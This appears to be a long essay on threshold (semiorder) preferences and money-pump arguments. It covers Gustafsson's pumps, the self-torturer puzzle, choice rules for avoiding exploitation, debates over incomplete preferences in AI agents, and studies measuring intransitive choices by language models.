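The reasoning at the first and third offers uses what Gustafsson calls precautionary backward induction. Under this principle, it is irrational to choose X over Y if some possible result of X is worse than some possible result of Y, and no possible result of Y is worse than any possible result of X.

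Gustafsson defends this caution with a simpler series, in which the person can swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple minus a cent. Someone who makes both swaps has paid a cent for an apple they already had. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational. It can't be the second swap, because the free apple is no longer available and the person has no preference between what remains, so it must be the first. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the person does next, the first swap is irrational even if they then keep the orange.

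This is hard to accept if the person knows that they will keep the orange. Consider a program that always keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers what is on offer. At the fourth offer of the Precaution Money Pump, it would keep the apple. At the third, it would therefore be choosing between the orange and the free apple, so it would also keep the apple there. It would then refuse to pay one cent or two. A program that instead accepts every offer when it has no preference would pay the cent. The result depends on how the program chooses when it has no preference, and the program can predict this.

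Gustafsson anticipates this objection and replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent expects, so certainty about the future doesn't weaken it. The agent would escape only if breaking its rule later were irrational. That would conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, his assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down also conflicts with this assumption. Under that policy, someone who turned down the apple for one cent would never accept it for two, so they would have no reason to pay at the start.

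The reply may be good enough for an argument about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI systems. A program only has to follow its rule for such choices and correctly predict that it will, even if rationality doesn't require that rule.

### Why a threshold is enough to stop the pump

The Precaution Money Pump doesn't work against a pure threshold agent, even if we accept Gustafsson's principle of caution. This follows from the definitions but is not a published result.

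Write A⁻ for A with one charge, A⁼ for A with two charges and B⁻ for B with one charge. The pump needs all of the following:

- A ≻ A⁻ ≻ A⁼, so that the agent notices each charge on A
- B ≻ B⁻, so that it notices the charge on B
- the agent doesn't prefer A to B⁻
- the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁼

Strict preference is transitive in an interval order, so A ≻ A⁼. Applying the two-pairs condition to A ≻ A⁼ and B ≻ B⁻ gives A ≻ B⁻ or B ≻ A⁼, which contradicts the last two requirements. So an agent whose preferences form an interval order cannot have the pattern the pump requires. Every semiorder is an interval order, so the result also holds for agents with constant thresholds.

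The trips to Austin and Boston, free or for a dollar, showed the same pattern. Someone who can't compare an apple and an orange can show this pattern because no single scale measures both fruits.

Suppose the coffee agent has a cup with three lumps, worth 1.2, and the exploiter can offer a cup with four, worth 1.8. Each charge lowers utility by 1.1, because the agent wouldn't notice a loss of 1 or less. At the fourth offer, the agent is indifferent between three lumps for free (1.2) and four with a charge (0.7). At the third offer, it takes four lumps for free, because waiting might leave it with only 0.7. But at the first two offers, keeping its own cup would leave it with 0.1 or −1.0, so it prefers to wait for the four-lump cup. It ends up with more sugar and pays nothing.

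A different series of offers wouldn't do any better if the agent has a constant threshold, foresees the whole series and is cautious in Gustafsson's sense. At every point, the results the agent might end up with include the best one still available, and all are within one threshold of it. We can show this by working back from the end, where it is trivially true because only one result is left. Now suppose it is true after each of two possible choices, the first of which can lead to the best result, m. Every result that might follow from the first choice is within one threshold of m, so the agent never prefers a result of the second choice to any of them. If the second choice might lead to something more than one threshold below m, caution rules it out. If not, every possible result of either choice is within one threshold of m.

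By the same reasoning at each earlier choice, everything the agent might end up with is within one threshold of the best result in the series. If the agent can keep A for free and would notice the charge on A⁻, it won't end up with A⁻. The argument extends to series with chance events if the agent follows threshold expected utility, because if every shortfall is at most one threshold, their average is too. The agent can still lose an amount too small for it to notice.

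Caution therefore costs the person with the apple a cent, paid to avoid a possible charge of two, but it keeps the threshold agent from drifting towards a noticeably worse result.

### When the agent can still notice the charge

This protection works only if the agent finds charges as hard to notice as other differences, and many bounded agents will not. The booking program from the previous section notices a one-dollar charge when it compares otherwise identical trips, but it needs an estimated difference of more than $50 to prefer one city to another. If it values two trips about equally, its preferences have the same pattern as those of the person with the apple and the orange, so the Precaution Money Pump works against it.

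Random error can have the same effect. Independent errors of equal size produce a semiorder, so the pump fails. But suppose the agent knows A well and B poorly. It estimates the utility of A without error, with or without charges, but its estimates for B and B⁻ have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Option | Utility | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 |
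| A⁻ | 0.05 | 0 |
| A⁼ | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| B⁻ | −0.6 | 1 |

The agent prefers one option to another if their utilities differ by more than one standard deviation of the error in the comparison. With bell-curve errors, it would then choose the better option more than about 84% of the time. It compares two versions of A without error, so it notices even a charge of 0.05. When it compares B with B⁻, the two errors combine to a standard deviation of about 1.41. The utilities differ by 1.5, so the agent prefers B. But when it compares A with B⁻, the difference is only 0.7 and the standard deviation is 1, so it has no preference. It also has no preference between B and A⁼, because their utilities differ by only 0.9.

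This meets all the pump's requirements, so a cautious agent pays 0.05 to keep A. The agent could in principle rank every option on a single utility scale, but its preferences here no longer form an interval order solely because some comparisons are noisier than others.

The example makes the exploiter's task harder than usual. If B⁻ is just B with a charge, an agent that overestimates B will probably overestimate B⁻ by the same amount. The errors then cancel when it compares the two, so it notices any charge on B as well. The pump can then work even if A and B are equally hard to judge. It only requires the agent to compare two versions of the same thing more accurately than it compares different things, which is surely common.

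It is less clear that the agent ought to be so cautious. In the example, it would choose B over A⁼ about 82% of the time. If it refused to pay at the start and then took B whenever it didn't accept A⁼, it would average about 0.73, compared with 0.05 if it pays. Under the principle of caution, this tendency doesn't count because 82% is just below the cutoff for a preference. An agent that knew how it tends to choose could refuse the first offer on that basis.

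### Rotating the outcomes

Gustafsson's other way to turn intransitive indifference into a circle doesn't rely on sourings to break ties. He uses gambles that give the same outcomes in different events. Suppose a wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker can choose among three gambles:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G₂ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
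| G₃ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On red, the drinker prefers the outcome of G₁ to that of G₂, since it has three lumps instead of one. On blue and green, the cups differ by only one lump, so the drinker is indifferent. *Money-Pump Arguments* appeals here to the Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance, which says that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if its outcome is at least as good in every event and strictly better in some event with positive probability. So the drinker should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, they should prefer G₂ to G₃, because of green, and G₃ to G₁, because of blue. These preferences form a cycle, which the Upfront Money Pump can exploit.

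An agent that follows threshold expected utility doesn't have these preferences. If the three colors are equally likely, each gamble has an expected utility of (1.2 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6, so the agent is indifferent among all three. No other probabilities produce a circle either, because a strict preference still requires higher expected utility. The agent avoids the pump by violating the dominance principle, so we have to ask whether violating it is irrational in itself.

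With equal probabilities, the gambles are the same lottery. Each gives a one-third chance of one lump, a one-third chance of two and a one-third chance of three, and they differ only in which color goes with which cup. An agent that cares only about outcomes and their probabilities should be indifferent among them. The dominance principle nevertheless requires it to prefer G₁ to G₂ and G₃ to G₁. A defender of Transitivity could blame the circle on the drinker's original preferences. But someone who accepts those preferences can reasonably conclude that the principle isn't suitable for agents with thresholds.

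Unequal probabilities make the principle look worse. If red has a probability of 10%, G₁ has a 10% chance of giving the agent 1.2 more than G₂ and a 90% chance of giving it 0.6 less, so G₁'s expected utility is 0.42 lower. The principle still requires the agent to prefer G₁, because it treats every difference below the threshold as zero. This is a mistake for an agent that ignores small differences only to save effort. A delivery robot may not bother to compare routes that differ by four seconds, but it still arrives four seconds later if it takes the slower one.

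The principle is more convincing for Gustafsson's own coffee drinker, who cares only about taste. If two cups taste the same to this drinker, they seem to lose nothing by getting one instead of the other, so G₁ offers them a possible gain with no loss. This gives them a good reason to accept the dominance principle, and if they do, the exploiter can pump them. So the argument has some force against agents for which differences below the threshold don't matter, but not against agents that merely fail to respond to those differences.

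Weaker dominance principles don't cause this trouble. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, contrasts the strong principle with a weak one that applies only if the agent strictly prefers one gamble's outcome in every event. He says only the weak one is "universally endorsed", though he thinks the usual game-theoretic objections to the strong one don't affect this pump. Threshold expected utility satisfies the weak principle because, if the difference in utility is greater than the threshold in every event, the average difference is too.

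Gustafsson first published this route in 2010, as an improvement on a 1987 argument by George Schumm. Schumm used options with three dimensions instead of three events. In his example, three breakfast trays each hold a coffee, a tea and a cocoa, and the drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar in any of them. One tray has three lumps in the coffee, one in the tea and two in the cocoa, and the other two trays rotate these amounts. Each tray is noticeably better than the next in one drink and not noticeably worse in the others, so the drinker seems to have cyclic preferences. Schumm concluded that one can't plausibly give up transitive indifference while keeping transitive strict preference.

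According to Mongin, Sven Ove Hansson objected in 1993 that this argument applies only to agents with intransitive indifference in all three dimensions. A person might have trouble tasting sugar in coffee but not in tea or cocoa. A threshold agent can also avoid the problem by applying its threshold to the tray as a whole. If it adds up the utilities of the drinks, and the tea and cocoa have the same utilities as the coffee, every tray is worth 1.8 and the agent is indifferent among them.

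Gustafsson's version seems to need only one set of intransitive preferences, because the same three outcomes appear in every event. Mongin replies that preferences can change with the event. His example is a climber who will choose among Mont Blanc, at 4,810 metres, Monte Rosa, at 4,633, and Gran Paradiso, at 4,061. The climber doesn't know whether his fitness in a year's time will be excellent, fair or mediocre. If it is excellent, he will find all three climbs equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrendous. He will care which mountain he climbs only if his fitness is fair, and even then he will notice only the largest difference in height. If the gambles depend on his fitness, he has at most one strict preference among them, which isn't enough for a circle.

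The exploiter could use a colored wheel instead, since the climber doesn't care about colors. Mongin answers that the climber is still uncertain about his fitness whichever color comes up, so each color covers cases in which his preferences differ. He adds that the agent may consider one of the colors impossible, whatever the exploiter says about the wheel, which is enough to break the circle. He concludes that the argument is valid but "restricted in scope". His objections don't apply to the coffee drinker, who trusts the wheel and whose taste in sugar doesn't depend on it. The pump still works if the drinker accepts the strong dominance principle.

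### The argument for Independence

Because of Fishburn's proof, a successful money pump for Independence would also rule out thresholds. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump for Independence, but that pump alone supports only a weaker axiom.

The pump targets an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. Suppose the agent holds the coin flip between B and C. The exploiter offers to let it keep this coin flip for a small fee. If it refuses and the coin lands on B, the exploiter will offer to swap B for A, and the agent will accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to swapping its coin flip for the one between A and C, which it likes less. So it pays, although it could have kept its coin flip for free by refusing both offers.

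This gives some support to Koida's condition, which forbids reversing a preference when both options are mixed with the same third lottery. A threshold agent satisfies that condition and violates Independence only when mixing turns its preference into indifference.

To rule out this kind of indifference, Gustafsson tries to derive a reversal from it. Suppose the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two after mixing each with C in the same proportion. The derivation has three steps:

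1. Find a soured version of A, A⁻, such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. The mixture of A and C is better than the same mixture of A⁻ and C, because the only difference between them is the souring.
3. The agent is indifferent between the mixture with B and the mixture with A, and prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with A⁻. By Transitivity, it prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A⁻.

The agent now prefers A⁻ to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A⁻, and this reversal makes the pump work. But the last step requires that an agent who is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to Z, also prefers X to Z, which need not be true of an agent with intransitive indifference. Gustafsson openly relies on his earlier defense of Transitivity here, so this argument can't replace that defense.

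The derivation fails even earlier for a pure threshold agent. Let A be coffee with five lumps, worth 2.4 to the coffee agent, and let B be coffee with one lump, worth 0. A charge of 1.2 on A gives A⁻, and the agent prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻ to B. Mix each of them with C so that C has a probability of 60%. The mixtures with A and B differ by 0.96, so the agent is indifferent between them. The mixtures with A and A⁻ differ by only 0.48, so it doesn't notice the souring either, and the second step fails. This always happens with a constant threshold, because A⁻ lies between A and B in utility, so if mixing makes the difference between A and B too small to notice, it does the same to the smaller difference between A and A⁻.

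When prices are certain, the booking program notices every charge on an otherwise identical option. An agent like this might pass the second step if it also notices a *chance* of a charge. It would then have to reject the use of Transitivity in the third step. That agent is more vulnerable to the Precaution Money Pump than to the pump for Independence.

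## Can such an agent be drained by losses too small for it to notice?

Such an agent can be drained if it accepts every swap it has no preference about. Suppose the coffee agent, whose threshold is 1, has a cup with eleven lumps of sugar. Each lump after the first adds 0.6 to its utility, so the cup is worth 6. Someone offers to swap it for a cup with ten lumps, then that cup for one with nine, and so on down to one lump. Each swap lowers the agent's utility by 0.6, which is below its threshold, so it is indifferent every time and may accept all ten. If it does, it ends up with a cup worth 0, having lost 6. The agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require it, so this isn't a forcing money pump.

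After two swaps the agent has lost 1.2 and would pay to get its first cup back. It will pay any price that leaves it with a gain of more than 1, so an exploiter can charge almost 0.2 at that point, or almost 5 by waiting until all ten swaps are done.

An agent that flips a coin whenever it is indifferent accepts half of these offers, so it loses 0.3 per offer on average. Its utility can also drift when nobody is exploiting it. Suppose half of the offers it meets would raise its utility by 0.6 and half would lower it by 0.6. It breaks even on average, but after 100 offers its utility has a standard deviation of about 4.2, more than four times its threshold. An agent whose threshold comes from random error is safer. If it picks the better of two neighbouring cups about 66% of the time, as in the earlier example, it accepts only 34% of the losing swaps, and it gains on average when good and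 bad offers are equally common.

Small risks can also add up. The delivery robot ignores a 0.05% risk of destruction, which lowers its expected utility by only 0.5. If it takes a route with that risk on 2,000 trips, its chance of being destroyed at some point is about 63%.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, gave philosophers their standard example of ruin by imperceptible steps. A person wears a device that sends an electric current through the body. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, and the person can't tell neighbouring settings apart, but some are excruciating. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the person gets $100,000 for each step up and can never step down. Each step seems worth taking, because it feels no worse and pays well. But someone who takes them all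 ends up in unbearable pain and would gladly return the money to be back at zero.

The self-torturer is in a worse position than the coffee agent. Suppose each step adds pain that costs her 0.6 in utility and money that adds 0.1. An agent that applies a threshold of 1 to the total is indifferent to the net change of −0.5, so it may refuse. The self-torturer ignores the imperceptible pain but counts the money, so she *prefers* to take every step. Since she also prefers zero to the highest setting, her strict preferences form a cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works against her. A bounded agent can end up in her position if it applies a threshold to each respect separately instead of to the total.

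Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that she can detect the small differences. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the reply, she has a trial period in which she tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. Because her descriptions of the lowest and highest settings differ, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often she uses each description. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. She should then expect more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money will stop making up for it. This works in principle, but to have even a 50% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, she would need over 30,000 trials at each setting.

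Tenenbaum and Raffman also object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe the setting on other occasions. They add that the puzzle arises even when there is no tipping point to find. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces the same choice every time, and no particular cigarette is the one to refuse. Similarly, the delivery robot's thousandth risky trip is no more dangerous than its first.

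According to White (2017), the most common solution to the self-torturer puzzle is to decide at the start on a reasonable plan for when to stop, and stick to it. White thinks this is incomplete, because its defenders have to say which plans are reasonable and why the self-torturer shouldn't abandon hers when she is offered the next $100,000.

If pain and money have utilities, it isn't hard to say which plans are reasonable. A post published alongside *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) points out that money is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it, so a few steps may be worth taking even if many are not. Suppose the pain of each step lowers utility by 0.6 and the nth payment raises it by 6/n. The best plan is to stop after nine or ten steps, for a total gain of about 11.6. Stopping anywhere from the fifth step to the sixteenth gives a total within 1 of that. An agent with a threshold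 of 1 would accept any of these plans and reject the plan to go on to the end, which would bring a net loss of more than 550.

Tenenbaum and Raffman keep the self-torturer's preferences and revise the theory of rational choice instead. They apply ordinary means-end reasoning to what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. *Do we have Vague Projects?* replies that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that these cases are versions of the paradox of the heap and give no reason to abandon utility maximization. The example with falling payments supports Elson's reply, at least for an agent that has utilities, because the agent's range of acceptable stopping points looks vague but follows from exact utilities and a threshold. Portmore, in *What’s a rational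 self-torturer to do?*, grants that every step satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping would, but argues that she still ought not to take some of those steps.

### Four ways of choosing

The coffee agent can avoid being drained without changing any of its preferences if it follows a suitable rule for choosing when it is indifferent. The table compares four rules for an agent with a constant threshold and outcomes that are certain.

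| Rule | What the agent does | Most it can fall below its starting option | Most it can fall below the best option within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Takes every offer unless it prefers what it has | No limit | No limit |
| Keep | Swaps only for something it prefers to what it has | No loss | No limit |
| Remember | Never takes an option that is strictly worse than one it has given up or refused | One threshold | No limit |
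| Plan | Compares whole plans at the start, picks one to which it prefers no other, and follows it | One threshold | One threshold |

Under the Accept rule, each swap can cost up to one threshold, so the possible loss grows with the number of swaps.

Under the Keep rule, every swap raises utility by more than one threshold, so the agent can't end up below where it started. But it misses improvements that come only in small steps. Suppose it has a cup with one lump and could trade up to eleven, one lump at a time. It refuses the cup with two lumps and never receives the later offers, so its utility stays at 0 when it could have reached 6.

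Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends keeping the status quo as rational for agents with incomplete preferences. Behavioural economists often explain this habit by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision has left the person better or worse off, and shows that fixed but incomplete preferences can also explain the habit. A threshold can likewise explain why an agent keeps two lumps when it has two and three when it has three, without assuming that its tastes have changed.

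The Remember rule is Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Let b be the utility of the best option the agent has given up or refused. The rule excludes any option worth less than b − 1, so the agent never ends up more than one threshold below b. In the series that starts with eleven lumps, the agent may accept ten but then refuses nine, because eleven lumps are worth 6 and nine are worth 4.8, a difference of more than 1.

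Thornley's proof that the policy never makes an agent act against a preference also applies to a threshold agent, because such an agent's strict preferences are transitive. If the agent can always keep what it has, it doesn't need the foresight that the proof assumes. Suppose nothing it has turned down is more than one threshold better than its present cup, and it is then offered a cup that it strictly prefers. The new cup is more than one threshold better than the present one, so it is better than everything the agent has turned down, and the policy allows the swap.

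Memory also helps the agent that flips coins. When half of its offers are 0.6 better and half are 0.6 worse, it breaks even without the rule. With the rule, it can never fall far below the best cup it has seen, and this limit rises whenever it sees a better one. It then gains about 0.1 per offer on average, as long as better cups exist.

An agent following the Plan rule chooses once from a list of whole plans, so the bound is the same as for any single choice from a list. The agent ends up with ten or eleven lumps, whether the offers run from eleven down to one or from one up to eleven.

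The last three rules all work less well for Quinn's self-torturer than for the coffee agent. Under the Keep rule, she takes every step because she prefers each one to stopping. Under the Remember rule, she eventually has to stop even though she would prefer to continue. The Plan rule leaves her without a plan, because for every stopping point she considers, there is another she prefers. The coffee agent avoids these problems because its strict preferences never form a cycle.

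### Comparing plans when preferences are incomplete

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a formal version of the Plan rule. At each stage, the agent looks at the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks one that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that, when outcomes are certain, an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it makes a new plan at each stage or works backward from the end. Without the condition about earlier stages, working backward doesn't guarantee this.

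These results apply to threshold agents only if we count a missing preference as incomparability and not as indifference. Petersen assumes that preferences are Suzumura consistent, and the coffee agent's preferences violate this assumption if it is indifferent between neighbouring cups. Petersen's basic rule for a single choice removes every option that is strictly worse than another, and then every option that the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed. Offered cups with one, two and three lumps, the coffee agent would remove the one-lump cup because it prefers three lumps, then the two-lump cup because it is indifferent between one and two, and then the three-lump cup because it is indifferent between two and three, so no option would be left. If neighbouring cups are incomparable instead, the rule removes only the one-lump cup.

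His proofs for uncertain outcomes don't carry over in the same way, because they represent the agent by a set of probability and utility functions, and a constant threshold doesn't fit that model. But if the agent follows threshold expected utility, we can apply the Plan rule's bound directly to expected utilities. At the start, the robot compares plans for all 2,000 trips. Taking the risky route twice lowers expected utility by just under 1, and three times by about 1.5, so every acceptable plan includes at most two risky trips.

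The Remember rule doesn't protect the robot. Once it has survived a risky trip, that risk is in the past, and the next risky trip is at most 0.5 worse than any single safe trip it turned down, so it could take the risky route every day. So could a robot that makes a new plan each morning and forgets the old one, since each plan can begin with a risky trip. The Keep rule protects the robot only if the safe route is its default.

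### Why should past options matter?

The Remember rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's principle that only options still within reach should matter. The Plan rule also conflicts with it if the agent sticks to its plan because it adopted that plan earlier. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of resolute choice, the practice of carrying out a plan that one wouldn't choose afresh. Some require an agent to act against its present preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson replies that the original preferences still look irrational if the agent had to replace them to avoid a loss, so he counts this way of escaping money pumps as support for money-pump arguments.

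A threshold agent needs only the mildest version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. When outcomes are certain, it never prefers to leave its plan, because no available option is more than one threshold better. When chance is involved, bad luck may make it prefer to abandon its plan. But it then switches only to an option with higher expected utility, so switching can't take it below the original bound.

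Gustafsson concedes that this approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it. He objects that if an agent has no preference between following a plan and leaving it, leaving it can't be irrational. The better option that once counted against leaving is no longer available, so it is a sunk cost. In the coffee example, the agent has swapped eleven lumps for ten and is now offered nine. It can't have eleven again, so on his view the eleven-lump cup gives it no reason to refuse nine.

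The best answer is that the agent is using the old eleven-lump cup to compare the cups it can still have, not trying to make up for losing it. It prefers eleven lumps to nine but not to ten, so ten must be better than nine. *Money-Pump Arguments* allows this kind of comparison elsewhere. Gustafsson defends a principle about when two outcomes count as the same by saying that a drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three and two does not.

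This answer works if differences below the threshold matter to the agent. It doesn't help a drinker who cares only about taste, or an agent whose options are incomparable, because neither has a hidden difference to discover. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a more general defence, analysing attachment to the status quo and the sunk cost effect as rational responses to incomplete preferences. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, similarly suggests that an agent with incommensurate options can reasonably keep the status quo as a rule of thumb. An agent that follows such a rule because it prevents losses can admit that no single departure from the rule would be wrong.

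### Does a safe agent end up with complete preferences?

The improvements that the Keep rule misses are central to the argument in Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they are stuck with mushroom.

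They can both do better by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes. If one swap comes up more often than the other, they can randomize the agreement, choosing the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

Their argument applies to any agent that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The coffee agent fits this description, with one lump as A, three as B and two as C. It has an even stronger incentive than John and David, because it has a single utility function and so nothing to bargain over. It only has to commit to accepting two lumps in exchange for one, and three in exchange for two.

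Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only agents that use the veto rule, which is a form of the Keep rule. An agent that looks ahead can choose by a better rule and keep its incomplete preferences, and one that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it is missing. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents consider the future when making agreements but not when trading. They answer that this makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand. They also admit that John and David may find no agreement they both like if they expect different offers. Thornley's reply shows that an agent can avoid the loss without removing its thresholds, but leaves open whether designers or training will remove them.

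In a related objection to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argued that once an agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences favoring that plan, and that behavior is what matters for safety. Petersen distinguishes what an agent's preferences require from what it happens to choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but not what it will choose next time. Suppose an agent can't compare A with B, and someone offers it A, a better version of A, and B. If it takes B, it may still take the better version of A if offered the same options again.

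Petersen also proves that when an agent keeps discovering options it hadn't foreseen, its memory can settle some of these open choices but not all. The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, so that the options fall into separate groups. A threshold agent doesn't meet this assumption, because it can compare one lump with four and four with two, but not one with two.

Once a threshold agent following the Remember rule has seen the best cup it will ever see, it may take any cup within one threshold of the best and refuses all others. An observer who saw only these later choices could describe them with complete and transitive preferences that have two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. Wentworth's objection is therefore partly right about this agent. But the inferred preferences are those of a satisficer, not an agent that maximizes the underlying utility, so they don't predict which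 acceptable cup the agent will take.

### What the rules demand of memory and foresight

The Keep rule is easy to follow because the agent only has to compare each offer with what it already has, but the Plan rule is much more demanding. Ten separate offers that the agent can accept or refuse allow 1,024 plans, and thirty allow more than a billion. The agent can avoid listing them all by working backward, but it still has to know which offers are coming and how likely they are. If an unexpected offer arrives, the bound covers only the plans the agent considered. Thornley argues that a loss due to ignorance of future offers isn't evidence of defective preferences. This is a reasonable defence of the preferences, but it doesn't protect the agent from such losses.

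An agent can follow the Remember rule without keeping track of every option it has refused. If it can store utility estimates, it needs to keep only the highest estimate among those options. If it can only compare options in pairs, it can remember one refused option and replace it whenever it refuses another that it strictly prefers to the remembered one. The remembered option is then at most one threshold below the best option refused, and the agent refuses anything more than one threshold below the remembered option. The agent therefore ends up at most two thresholds below the best option it has refused.

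The agent has to keep that memory. Suppose a program follows the Remember rule but begins each session with no record of earlier ones. An exploiter can take 0.6 from the program in each session before it refuses. After ten sessions the program has lost 6, as much as an agent with no rule loses in ten swaps. The program could prevent this by carrying a single number over between sessions.

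## What do tests of language models show about preference thresholds?

Many tests have examined whether large language models have consistent preferences. In tests that checked three options at a time, models chose in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 0% to about 15% of cases, depending on the model and the task. No published experiment seems to have measured a language model's preference threshold directly. Most of the existing tests couldn't detect one, because they make the model pick an option even when it has no preference.

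### How often do models choose in circles?

Language models rarely choose in a circle when the options are simple and numerical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. Four models never chose in a circle, seven did so in less than 5% of the triples that could reveal one, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in about 14%. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles that psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. They collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons.

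Models are less consistent when they judge text. In tests for *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Moral choices also produce circles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness, so a full set of comparisons had 21 pairs. They collected 60 sets and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely answer in every pair, but the model gave the higher-ranked answer a probability of at least 90% throughout in only eight of them. The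 remaining 24 sets, 40% of the total, each contained at least one circle. A single circle among a set's 35 triples is enough to rule out a consistent ranking, so the models chose in circles less than 40% of the time.

The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 how to build money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their inconsistent probabilities. They also tried to remove these inconsistencies by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. But a model can give circular answers without having circular strict preferences.

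### Forced choices can create circles

Suppose the coffee agent, with a threshold of 1 and utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for one, two and three lumps, must choose between two cups. If it has no preference, it chooses the first cup listed. When the tester always lists the cup with less sugar first, the agent chooses one lump over two, two over three, and three over one. These choices form a cycle, although the agent's only strict preference is for three lumps over one. When the tester always lists the cup with more sugar first, the agent chooses two over one, three over two, and three over one, which is a consistent ranking. If the agent instead flips a coin when it has no preference, a tester who asks about each pair once will see a cycle a quarter of the time.

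Language models often settle ties by position. When Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios labelled A and B, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one label, on average. To correct for this in their test of transitivity, Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Wasson and colleagues analysed the two orders separately. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the circles implied by the model's choices. A model with many near-ties would behave this way, but so would one with clear preferences and a very strong bias toward one position.

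A position bias can produce a threshold. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus b to the utility of whichever option comes first and picks the option with the higher total. It picks x over y in both orders only if u(x) > u(y) + b. If we count only these choices as preferences, and count choices that change with the order as indifference, the model's preferences form a semiorder with threshold b. Buchanan and Foster assume a constant bonus of this kind when they estimate the models' attitudes to risk. But they report that the bias matters only when portfolios are identical or nearly so, which suggests that the bonus shrinks as the options become more different. Their averages don't show how different two portfolios must be before position stops mattering.

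A few tests let the model decline to choose, but they don't use those answers to look for a threshold. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the possible answers to moral dilemmas, then leaves them out when ranking a model's values. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and lets models answer "Indifferent". But its Completeness test counts undecided answers, and answers that change with the order of the options, as violations. Its Independence test records a violation when mixing both options with a third *reverses* the model's preference. Mixing never reverses a threshold agent's preference, so the agent could pass this test even though it violates Independence.

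Wasson and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. The instructions asked for only the number of the worse situation, so the low probabilities show that Gemini follows instructions and don't show that it always has a preference.

### Do reasoning and scale make models more consistent?

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between descriptions of possible outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Their method, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) summarizes, gives each outcome a utility with random error. The fit was better for larger models, and they concluded that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable.

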